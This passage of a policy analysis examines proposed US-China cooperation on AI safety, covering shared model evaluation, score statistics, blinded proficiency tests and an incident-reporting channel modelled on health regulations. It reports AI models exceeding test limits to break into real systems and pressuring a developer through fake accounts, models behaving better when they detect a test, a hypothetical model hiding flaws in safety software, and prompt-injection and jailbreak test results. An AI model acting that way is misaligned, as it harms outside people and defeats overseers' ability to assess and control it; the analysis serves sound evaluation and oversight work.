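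Sheehan does not expect either side to trust the other. If a Chinese official said that China took a risk seriously, American specialists could not simply believe it, but they could ask how China tests for the risk and judge from the answer whether anyone had thought hard about it. The answer would be better evidence of competence than of intentions. Well-informed officials might still serve a government that ignores their advice, and a government with something to hide could send its best people to the meeting.

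The proposal has a practical strength, because neither country loses its own safeguards if the dialogue ends. This independence is also a weakness, because parallel safety work creates no regular need like the one for fresh influenza viruses, so a politician could cancel a meeting without causing immediate harm.

Sheehan also insists that the dialogue must not involve bargaining. If Chinese officials offered better safety in return for more American chips, he thinks the United States should walk away, because a government that adopted safeguards only as a concession would implement them badly. This is a good reason to give the dialogue its own staff, since negotiators who also trade tariff cuts will find it hard not to bargain over safety.

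Sheehan accepts that working in parallel might not be enough and treats binding agreements as a bonus. More ambitious proposals, such as Plan A, would have the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel thinks China might see such a deal as a disguised attempt to contain it, and doubts that it would accept the openness arms control requires.

### What Chinese scholars and officials ask for

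Chinese scholars broadly welcomed the dialogue in May but attached conditions. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted exchanges on incident reporting, model evaluation methods and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. She insisted that these exchanges be reciprocal and said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. She also warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict ordinary research, open-source models or the movement of scientists.

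Her condition is reasonable, but it conflicts with American worries about leakage. RAND judged in early 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety research, so China would probably learn more than the United States from an equal exchange of testing methods. Sheehan thinks that lead is far from guaranteed and that future breakthroughs could come from China. The two sides could also share information on different subjects, with Chinese regulators explaining how their reporting and registration systems work and American evaluators explaining their general approach to testing.

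Two scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing made narrower suggestions. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and proposed technical exchanges on evaluation, agreement on terms and exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, together or separately. She feared that one country might mistake a malfunctioning system for an attack. Sun Chenghao wanted to build on the nuclear statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding practical rules for assessing risk. He did not think a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was realistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses to rule out.

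Chinese officials want a wider forum than Washington does. In Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and to guard against risks. Cai similarly argued that a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club. Including more countries could make the arrangement more durable, as it did for influenza, but it would slow any agreement on what two laboratories should do in the near term.

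### The American reliance on a lead

Bessent has described the administration's hopes for the talks in fairly cooperative terms. In the speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, he said the two countries could work together to reduce risk while continuing to compete. But he also calls the American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. Trump was reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

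On this view, the United States can talk to China because it is ahead, and should not agree to anything that would let China catch up. A lead offers some protection, because American developers may find a new kind of dangerous behaviour first and have time to prepare before Chinese models show it. But a lead does not stop a Chinese model from causing an accident abroad, or protect against an accident in the more advanced American model.

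Some former US officials give a different reason for talking. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports their view that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities. This argument could persuade sceptics in Congress, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they come to see the dialogue as intelligence gathering, they will send people who know less or tell their delegates to say less.

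### The case for not talking

Some American critics would rather not hold the dialogue at all. In Kimmel's summary, they argue that Beijing has good reason to offer little and let negotiations drag on, since delay preserves a situation it likes. Both governments might also want talks mainly for show, to add an item to a summit statement or look responsible while avoiding binding rules.

The talks do not seem to have held back American policy so far, since Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the presidents met. This weakens the argument about delay. The argument that the talks are for show is harder to answer, because the two governments have announced a dialogue, a channel and a principle on military AI but have not publicly shown that their specialists have settled anything.

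Critics also doubt that the two sides mean the same thing by the same terms. In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American might take this to mean that a model obeys its operators and does not harm users, while a Chinese official might also mean that China does not depend on foreign technology. Such differences are a reason to start by defining terms, as the Chinese side apparently intended to do in November, and to distrust any broad statement signed before the two sides agree on definitions.

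The critics' best historical example is the 2015 promise by Xi and President Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies. The promise covered only theft intended to give those companies an advantage, and neither government trusted the other to judge intent. Kimmel describes it as short-lived and unenforceable. In AI safety talks, negotiators could avoid part of this problem by asking about facts that specialists can discuss, such as whether a developer tested a model before release, rather than about motives.

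Kimmel concedes many of the critics' complaints, including China's slow enforcement of earlier promises and its use of American models' outputs to train its own. He proposes leaving export controls to economic talks, accepting that the two governments will never agree on censorship, and cooperating on the dangers that remain. This works only if Beijing is willing to discuss those dangers before it catches up. Kimmel notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating limits while it is behind. If it takes the same approach to AI, and American policy is always to stay ahead, China will have no obvious point at which to start negotiating.

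## How a shared evaluation of AI models would work

On 10 November 2026 Bessent said that the United States and China expected to compare how they review advanced models before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Neither government appears to have published a method for this comparison. They will need one, because two competent laboratories can test the same model and get different scores, and American and Chinese laboratories would often test different models.

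### How an evaluation is run

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a model can find security flaws in software. Its staff first define the ability they want to measure, since spotting a flaw is different from exploiting it. They collect test items, say 200 short programs that each contain a known flaw. Then they write a protocol fixing what they will tell the model, which tools it may use, how many attempts it gets and how they will mark its answers. They try the test on a few items to catch mistakes, then run the rest and keep full records. Finally, they read some of the records, because a low score may only mean the model misunderstood the instructions.

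The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide to this process, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States but not China. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until it shifted its focus to measurement.

Evaluators often have to adjust the prompt and settings to find out what a model can do, a process called capability elicitation. The network advises them to make these adjustments on one set of items and calculate the final score on another. If they use the same items for both, they may choose a prompt that works well on those 200 programs but few others, and the score will be too high.

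The guide covers only tests that a computer can mark, and mostly tests of ability. It leaves out tests of how a model tends to behave and tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Two governments that adopted it would still have to work out how to test for loss of control.

### Why two laboratories get different scores

| Choice | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | A model may misread unclear instructions or answer in a format that the marking program rejects |
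| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own answer |
| Attempts | More attempts give more chances to succeed |
| Reasoning effort | Models generally do better when they work for longer, at greater cost |
| Safeguards | A model may refuse a task that it is able to do |
| Hosting | The company running the model may use a compressed version or limit how much text it can read |
| Marking | Human markers and AI judges may disagree about the same answer |

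A model's score can depend heavily on how many attempts it gets. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 30 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Two laboratories could therefore test the same model correctly and report 30 per cent and 83 per cent. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, because a hacker can keep trying.

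Even with identical settings, scores vary by chance. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory test the same model, each on 200 items drawn at random from the same large pool. The American laboratory gets 60 per cent and the Chinese laboratory 54 per cent. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n items. Treating the two samples as independent, the standard error of the difference is

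√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.54 × 0.46/200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points.

The 6-point gap is only 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. Two laboratories with equivalent methods would see a gap at least this large in about 22 per cent of comparisons, so it is weak evidence that their methods differ. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 16 points, which is too wide to give more than weak evidence that the methods agree. Each laboratory would need more than 1,000 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 6 points.

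The two laboratories could learn more by using the same 200 items and comparing their results item by item. Suppose the American laboratory marked 120 answers correct and the Chinese laboratory 108, a gap of 6 percentage points. If they disagree on only 20 items, with 16 marked correct only by the American laboratory and 4 only by the Chinese one, the standard error falls to 2.2 points and chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If they disagree on 80 items, split 46 to 34, the standard error is 4.5 points and chance remains a good explanation. Each laboratory should also run the test twice, because a model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

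### Four possible designs

| Design | What each side gives | What each side learns | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common protocol, with each side testing its own models | Its methods and summary results | Whether the other side tests for a danger, and how carefully | Selective reporting |
| Each side tests the other's public models | Little beyond what its companies have already released | How the other's models behave in its own tests | Political use of the results |
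| A third party tests both sides' models | Access to models and internal evidence | An outsider's judgement | Leaks, or conclusions that nobody else can check |
| A blinded proficiency test on a harmless model | Staff time and its answers | Whether the two laboratories' methods work | False confidence about more dangerous models |

### A common protocol

Bessent's description most closely matches a common protocol. The two governments would agree on definitions, types of test item and scoring rules. Each would then test its own country's models and send the other a summary, so neither would have to hand over a model.

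The participants would have to decide how much of the evaluation to standardise. The network recommends that evaluators always mark answers in the same way, but says they may need different prompts to find out what each model can do at its best. For example, using the same English prompt for every model might understate the ability of one that works better in Chinese.

The network's members have practised this kind of work in three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open-weight models, which anyone can download. The second tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

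The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led those on hacking. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the fraud and leakage tests. The participants assembled 158 tasks, mostly from public collections, and gave them to two models in English and eight other languages, including Mandarin. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were ordinary requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or posting a batch of tweets that included a password. The tools were simulated, so no agent could actually send money or post anything.

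Two other models judged each agent's behaviour, and people then checked the judgements. On ambiguous tasks, an agent failed if it did something harmful, couldn't use the tools or refused a reasonable request. A low pass rate could therefore mean that a model was dangerous, incompetent or too cautious, and two governments comparing only pass rates would not know which.

The participants said that they cared more about methods than about the models' scores. Singapore AISI, the country's AI safety institute, later reported that agents had difficulty handling sensitive data even in harmless tasks, and that human and automated markers could disagree because they interpreted a task's context differently. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes a follow-up test in which Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart used more realistic tasks. A two-country test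 like this would be easier for Washington and Beijing to copy than a ten-member network.

These institutes trust each other more than the American and Chinese governments do. A laboratory could run a test five times and report only the most favorable run. Preregistration, in which laboratories agree on their methods and aims before collecting data, makes such selective reporting less likely to happen by accident or self-deception, but it does not stop a laboratory from lying about the result.

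### Testing each other's public models

Neither government needs an agreement to test models released by the other side's companies, and the United States already does so. In 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test items), according to GovConExec. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports in its summary that the Chinese models lagged on performance, cost, security and adoption.

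The security results were the most relevant to safety. CAISI's testers tried to hijack AI agents by planting malicious instructions in the material the agents were working on. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that agents using one DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents using American models. In tests of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safety training, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

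A Chinese engineer could use these findings to make DeepSeek's models safer. But CAISI published them alongside a price comparison and a finding that the models repeated Communist Party narratives. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Officials in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the evaluation was partly a sales pitch for American AI. If the two governments want their specialists to act on each other's results, they should send security findings privately to the developer before publishing them, and leave out price comparisons.

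The performance comparison is also out of date. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were about 3 per cent behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Because results go out of date quickly, the two sides would need to repeat their tests with each important release.

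Chinese institutions test for similar dangers. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published tests of Chinese and American models in seven areas, including hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and deception. It found that no model had crossed its red lines, but it could not rule out that most had reached a lower warning level for biological and chemical risks. These results are old too, but they show that Chinese evaluators have the skills and interests needed for a technical exchange.

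Access is unequal because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the most capable American models are closed. An American laboratory can download a DeepSeek model, run it on its own computers and examine it for as long as it likes. A Chinese laboratory testing a closed American model depends on a service that the model's owner can change or withdraw. CAISI and a Chinese institute could still take a useful first step by testing the same open-weight model and comparing their results item by item.

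### A third party

An outside evaluator could examine material that neither side would show the other. The closest example is METR, an American nonprofit that assesses the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part. Fierce competitors can therefore accept the same evaluator. But all four are American, and a Chinese developer would have good reason to worry about what an American nonprofit might have to tell its own government.

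Another difficulty is that an evaluator may be unable to publish its best evidence, as METR's later work with Anthropic shows. In August 2026 Anthropic released a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

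After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government that read only the public report would therefore have thought too highly of the company's safeguards. Anthropic could also have vetoed or censored the review, but did neither.

The problem was greater in METR's next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. By then, Anthropic had given METR's researchers employee-like access to its internal systems (Abdullahi, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, 2026). The evaluators could share their main conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it wanted to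 withhold anything that might help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trusted METR completely could not tell whether they would have drawn the same conclusions from it.

The deeper access still let the evaluators judge the models better than they could have from outside. In a companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

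METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. If Washington and Beijing gave a shared evaluator the same right of disclosure, it could tell them "we agree, but for reasons we cannot show you", and they would at least know how much they were taking on trust.

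The two governments would also need an evaluator that both accept. Singapore's institute is a plausible candidate because it has led joint tests that included Mandarin. Neither government appears to have proposed it, and a public institute in a small country might struggle to resist pressure from either.

Outside testing can also cause accidents. On 4 August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its tests of how well Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, could hack. The institute had asked the model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer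 to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

Four other incidents happened because an outside partner of Anthropic had set up its tests badly. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet and broke into real systems (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Between friendly institutions, such accidents lead to apologies and investigations. If a Chinese laboratory were testing an American model and the model broke into an American company, officials in Washington would see an intrusion from China. The two sides should therefore agree on how to isolate models before testing any for hacking, and their early tests should cover subjects that do not need an internet connection.

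### A blinded proficiency test

Influenza laboratories check each other by testing identical samples without knowing what they contain. AI laboratories could do something similar with several versions of a small, harmless open-weight model. An organiser might teach one version to solve puzzles in an invented code, teach another to do so only when the prompt contains a certain phrase, and leave a third unchanged. Laboratories in both countries would receive the versions labelled only by number, test them and report what each version can do. The organiser would compare their reports with the known answers.

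Searching for the hidden ability would test skills that matter for evaluating dangerous models, because a laboratory that missed it might also miss a real model's ability to hack. The laboratories would not have to reveal the elicitation methods they used to find it, and they would learn nothing about each other's best models. A mistake would embarrass only the laboratory that made it, and the organiser could reduce that embarrassment by giving each laboratory its score privately and publishing the overall results without names.

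There seems to be no US-China test of this kind. The network's third exercise was similar in that several institutes analysed the same models and had people check the AI judges' marking. However, it was meant to develop methods rather than to grade laboratories against known answers.

A small model with a planted trick is much simpler than the models governments worry about, so a laboratory might find every invented code and still fail with an advanced model that can recognise a test. A proficiency test also measures skill, not honesty. It is still the best design to start with, because it costs little, reveals almost nothing sensitive, and would help both sides interpret each other's later tests. If the two laboratories cannot agree about a harmless model, comparing their reports on dangerous ones will be pointless.

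### Models that recognise tests, and leaked answers

A model may behave better when it detects a test. The network advises evaluators to report any output that mentions a suspected test, but warns that a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this. In March, METR (2026) raised the problem as a weakness in Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6.

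The British incident shows that the problem can divide even friendly evaluators. Anthropic and the UK institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they examined, and that newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising that they were being tested. An American and a Chinese laboratory would find the same disagreement harder to settle, because each might suspect the other of defending its own country's models.

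At a Brookings Institution event in October, Sheehan proposed that specialists from the two countries discuss how to evaluate loss of control, how to test models that may act differently under observation, and how to build test environments that can contain them. The second topic is a good subject for a joint project because evaluators in both countries face the same problem and can study much of it with harmless tasks. The work carries some risk because a developer who knows exactly what gives a test away could also train a model to look safe.

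Leaked test items cause a more ordinary kind of error. If a model has seen the answers during training, a high score may only show that it remembers them. About 34 per cent of the tasks in one of METR's best-known collections have public solutions, as METR acknowledges and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Suppose a model can solve half of a 200-item test without having seen the answers, but 68 of the items have leaked and it gets all of those right. It will score 67 per cent instead of 50, an error almost three times as large as the gap between the two laboratories in the earlier example.

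Evaluators usually keep test items secret so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes the items hard to share. Each laboratory that receives a test could leak it, and each government might suspect the other of passing the answers to its companies. The two sides could use public items to agree on a method, then write new private items for the actual evaluation.

### Dangerous questions and unreleased models

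Each side could keep its weapons questions secret and exchange only scores. The two sides would then have to find out whether their sets were equally difficult. One way is for each side to give its set to a similar group of human experts. If American biologists score 35 per cent on the American questions and Chinese biologists score 50 per cent on the Chinese ones, a model's scores on the two sets shouldn't be compared directly. Each side could also run its questions on the same open-weight model and report the result.

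A laboratory might still change its questions after seeing how its own country's model performed. To guard against this, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the question file in advance. This is a short code calculated from the file, and an edited file would produce a different code. A trusted inspector could later recalculate the code and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the questions had not changed, but not that they were good questions.

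Castro, an American technology policy analyst, goes further in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (Castro, 2025). He proposes joint exercises in which researchers look for ways to misuse advanced models, under academic or multilateral arrangements that protect intellectual property. He argues that this requires only technical competence and coordination, not trust. That seems too optimistic, because a successful exercise would give every participant a working method of misusing a model. His other suggestion, that the two sides compare their benchmarking tools, is much easier to accept.

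China's own rules could also limit what its laboratories share. Its commerce and science ministries have proposed adding 23 AI-related technologies to the export-control list, partly because they fear AI could escape control. They say normal international exchanges would continue, but a cautious Chinese institute might wait for permission before sending its testing software abroad.

Hidden models are the hardest obstacle, because no test can cover a model that the evaluator does not know about. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which was the company's most capable model in mid-July, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 overall. Anthropic had not released it, so a foreign laboratory that tested all of the company's released models would have missed it. A Chinese developer or either country's military could also have a model that such testing would miss.

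Anthropic disclosed Model 2 voluntarily. The two governments could ask their leading developers for a similar statement, saying only whether they have a stronger unreleased model and whether anyone has tested it for particular dangers. The statement would reveal less than a test score, but no one could verify it without access to the company. Governments that exchange results should therefore state which models the results cover and not present them as a measure of everything a country has built.

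### What carries over from influenza

Of the influenza experts' practices, regular meetings carry over best to AI evaluation. New models appear every few months, so AI evaluators have as much reason to meet often as influenza experts do. Proficiency testing also carries over, as long as an organiser can make reference models with known answers.

A third-party host is a weaker fit. WHO brings together American and Chinese influenza scientists, but China does not belong to the network of AI institutes. The United States does, although it did not take part in the third joint exercise. In February 2026 CAISI promised to keep advocating "for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions (NIST, 2026). China might see joining as accepting rules that others wrote, the objection Cai raised about American frameworks. Chinese laboratories can still use the network's guide, because it is public.

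Shared AI evaluation has no good equivalent of the physical virus sample. When a laboratory in Beijing sends a virus to one in Atlanta, both have the same virus, and China loses little commercially. A closed AI model is very valuable to its owner, and anyone who obtained a full copy could use it. Evaluators can practice on open-weight models, but these are no substitute for the most capable closed systems. An AI test may also become worthless once developers have seen the questions, whereas a virus test stays useful after the other laboratory learns how it works.

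The largest difference from cooperation on flu is that AI evaluation produces nothing both sides need as regularly as a flu vaccine. American and Chinese developers can each release a model without test results from the other country. Regular evaluation would be harder to abandon if each side relied on the other for something it could not easily produce itself, such as early warning of a weakness in both countries' models.

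## How governments would report AI incidents to each other

It is easier for a government to warn another about an AI incident than to take part in a shared evaluation, because it can explain what went wrong without revealing how it tests its models. But the United States and China have not published any rules for using their new incident channel, and a company whose model misbehaves may have no duty to tell even its own government.

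### What the two governments have published

Each government describes the channel in one sentence. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the countries agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) has nearly the same sentence, but uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI". This is probably only a difference in vocabulary, but an official could use it to argue that the channel is only for the most advanced models.

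ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported both this channel and a planned military memorandum on crisis communication. Neither government has explained whether this channel or the memorandum would handle an accident with a military AI system.

According to Stanciuc, Bessent presented the American proposal of 20 September, which covered only national security incidents, as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. The details were evidently unsettled even after the summit. On 3 October, a week after both governments announced the channel, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as something Washington was going to propose.

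In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the channel would let either nation promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), which summarises the text released by the Treasury. On this description, each government would report on its own country's models. It is clear enough which government would report an incident involving a closed model that runs on its developer's computers, but less clear when criminals in a third country have modified an open-weight Chinese model.

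This was an American description of a joint project, and Beijing has not publicly confirmed the details. Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the AI dialogue but not the incident channel. The omission may mean nothing, since this was a short report on a gala dinner.

The public statements leave out most of what an official would need to know to use the channel:

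- how serious an incident must be, and whether a near miss counts
- who sends and receives the messages, and whether anyone is on duty at night
- how many hours or days a government has to send a warning
- whether the other government must reply
- what the two sides owe each other afterwards, such as a technical report.

EconoTimes pointed out several of these gaps a week after the speech. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one country could still misread a technical event as an attack unless governments share criteria for giving notice and an understanding of how to respond.

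### A report from start to finish

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent that negotiates electricity contracts. The agent finds a way onto the internet and, looking for prices, breaks into the billing computers of an electricity company in Texas. It changes nothing, and its developer stops it after nine hours.

Someone at the developer has to notice what the agent did. An engineer who sees odd traffic in the logs may take it for a bug and fix it without reporting it. A company that barely monitors its tests will find fewer incidents than a careful one, so it will have less to report and may look safer.

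The company then has to tell its government. Its lawyers will warn that a report could lead to a fine at home, a lawsuit in Texas or American sanctions. If the target in Texas has not noticed the intrusion, the company has a strong incentive to say nothing, because the target may never find out.

The regulator that hears from the company probably can't contact Washington by itself, so other officials must decide whether to send a warning, and it isn't obvious which ones. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists at least four Chinese agencies that supported the earlier AI talks, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, but the Treasury now leads it. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, when the two delegations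 met in Geneva in 2024, American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials. A mismatch like that could make an urgent message useless if the person who receives it does not understand it.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that governments need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up. It warns that without them, an endorsement by the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

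The officials also have to weigh the costs. Let c be what a warning costs the sender in embarrassment and lost secrets, p the chance that the other side will mistake the incident for an attack if it hears nothing, and L the damage the sender would suffer from that mistake. If a warning reduces the chance of a mistake by a fraction r, sending it is worthwhile when

r × p × L > c.

Suppose L is 1,000 times c and a warning would halve the risk, so r is 0.5. The government should then send the warning if p is above 0.2 per cent. If officials expect politicians abroad to use the warning against them, as happened with the Wuhan laboratory, c might be 50 times larger, which would raise the threshold to 10 per cent. Officials would then not report most incidents, because p would be below that threshold.

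If they decide to warn, they still have to agree on the message. A useful message could be short, listing only when the agent acted, which internet addresses it used, which computers it entered, whether it has stopped and whom to call. The Texas company could check the details of the incident against its own logs. They could leave out how the agent escaped, which is the information most likely to help a competitor.

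Someone also has to be on duty to read the message when it arrives. In winter, 6 p.m. on Friday in Washington is 7 a.m. on Saturday in Beijing, so a Beijing office that kept normal hours would not read a message sent then until Monday.

The receiving government has its own reasons to stay silent. If American officials reply that they already knew about the intrusion, they reveal something about how they detect hackers, and if they say they didn't know, they admit a weakness. The safest rule would require only an acknowledgement that the message arrived, which a duty officer could send without asking anyone.

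A full technical account could follow some weeks later. It would be the most useful for preventing a repeat, but also the easiest to withhold, because the danger of a misunderstanding would have passed by then. The company would want to protect its methods, and its lawyers would worry about admitting fault, though a no-guarantee clause like the one in the 1979 physics accord could ease that worry.

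### How countries report outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which countries rewrote in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, set out what governments must tell WHO about dangerous outbreaks. They offer a model for most of what the AI arrangement lacks.

| Question | Health regulations | AI incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives messages? | A national office that WHO can reach at any hour | Not published |
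| What must a government report? | Any case of four named diseases, and other events that meet a four-question test | "Serious" incidents, with no published definition |
| How quickly? | 48 hours to assess an urgent report, then 24 hours to notify WHO | "Promptly", in the summary of Bessent's speech |
| Must anyone reply? | A government has 24 hours to answer or acknowledge a query from WHO | Not published |
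| What happens next? | The government keeps sending details, such as laboratory results and case numbers | Not published |

The four diseases are smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. H7N9 in 2013 belonged to the last group, so Chinese officials did not have to debate whether to report it. For other events, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact serious?
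2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Officials must notify WHO if they answer yes to any two of the questions, even if nobody yet knows the cause. If an event falls short of that threshold, they can still consult WHO confidentially.

WHO can also ask a country to explain a news report or a tip from another government, without waiting for that country to come forward. This gives governments less reason to stay silent, because an outbreak is likely to become known anyway. The AI channel has no such third party. If Beijing said nothing about the agent in Texas, only the Americans could ask, and their question might sound like an accusation.

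The regulations set no penalty for missing these deadlines. WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline. The regulations still gave WHO a clear basis for asking and made the delay easy to measure.

The United States has withdrawn from WHO, so the regulations are an awkward model to recommend in Washington. But the two governments could copy the duty officers, the test and the deadlines without involving WHO.

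### The four questions applied to AI

The test works less well for AI. Here it is for three invented incidents, starting with the agent in Texas. In the second, a customer service program sends thousands of people in the other country false refund notices. In the third, a laboratory discovers that its most advanced model has been hiding flaws in the laboratory's safety software, although nothing has left the building.

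| Health question, adapted to AI | Agent in Texas | False refunds | Hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious impact? | Arguable | No | Arguable |
| Unusual or unexpected? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk of international spread? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk of restrictions by other countries? | Yes | No | No, while it stays secret |
| Result | Notify | Notify | Unclear |

The test requires a warning about the refunds, which are only a nuisance, and leaves unclear whether the model that deceived its makers requires one. Two of the questions are too easy to answer yes to, because most software on the internet can affect people abroad and almost any new failure of an AI system is unexpected. The second question also gets worse with time. If AI agents escape every month, escapes will stop being unusual even though they are no less dangerous.

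The seriousness of an AI incident is also hard to judge. Under the health regulations, officials are supposed to consider what an outbreak might do as well as what it has done, and to look for listed warning signs, such as illness among health workers, that epidemiologists learned from many earlier outbreaks. AI specialists have no comparable list that both governments accept, so American and Chinese officials could look at the same hidden flaws and disagree in good faith about how serious they are.

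The regulations also assume that an outbreak happens in a particular country, whose government reports it. The agent in the example belongs to a Chinese company and might be running on rented servers in Singapore while it does damage in Texas. The regulations partly address this problem by saying that countries should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as they can, about risks they detect outside their own territory. An AI channel could have a similar rule, under which the first government to detect the agent would report it, regardless of who made it.

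The health questions' largest omission is whether someone might mistake the event for an attack. Preventing that mistake is the main reason for having an AI channel. A better test for AI might use these questions instead, again with two yes answers requiring a warning.

| Revised question | Agent in Texas | False refunds | Hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it have caused deaths or major damage if nobody had stopped it? | No | No | Yes |
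| Did it reach people or computers in the other country? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate act? | Yes | No | No |
| Is the system, or a copy of it, still out of control? | No | No | No |
| Result | Warn | No warning | No warning |

These results are more sensible. The hidden flaws matter a great deal, but they do not require an urgent message. Specialists could discuss them at the next meeting of the AI dialogue, if the laboratory's government agreed.

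The revised test has weaknesses too. Its third question requires officials to guess how their rival will interpret events, and crises often start when officials guess wrong. The test would also require a government to warn its rival if thieves stole a powerful model, because the model could do great damage and would be out of its developer's control. Doing so would mean admitting that its own security had failed, so the government would probably keep quiet, especially if it suspected the rival of the theft.

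The regulations allow up to three days in total, which also looks slow for software. An AI agent can enter many computers in an hour, and engineers who find an intruder will start looking for a culprit the same day. A short first notice within a few hours, followed by corrections, would suit AI better.

### The Australian Medicare portal

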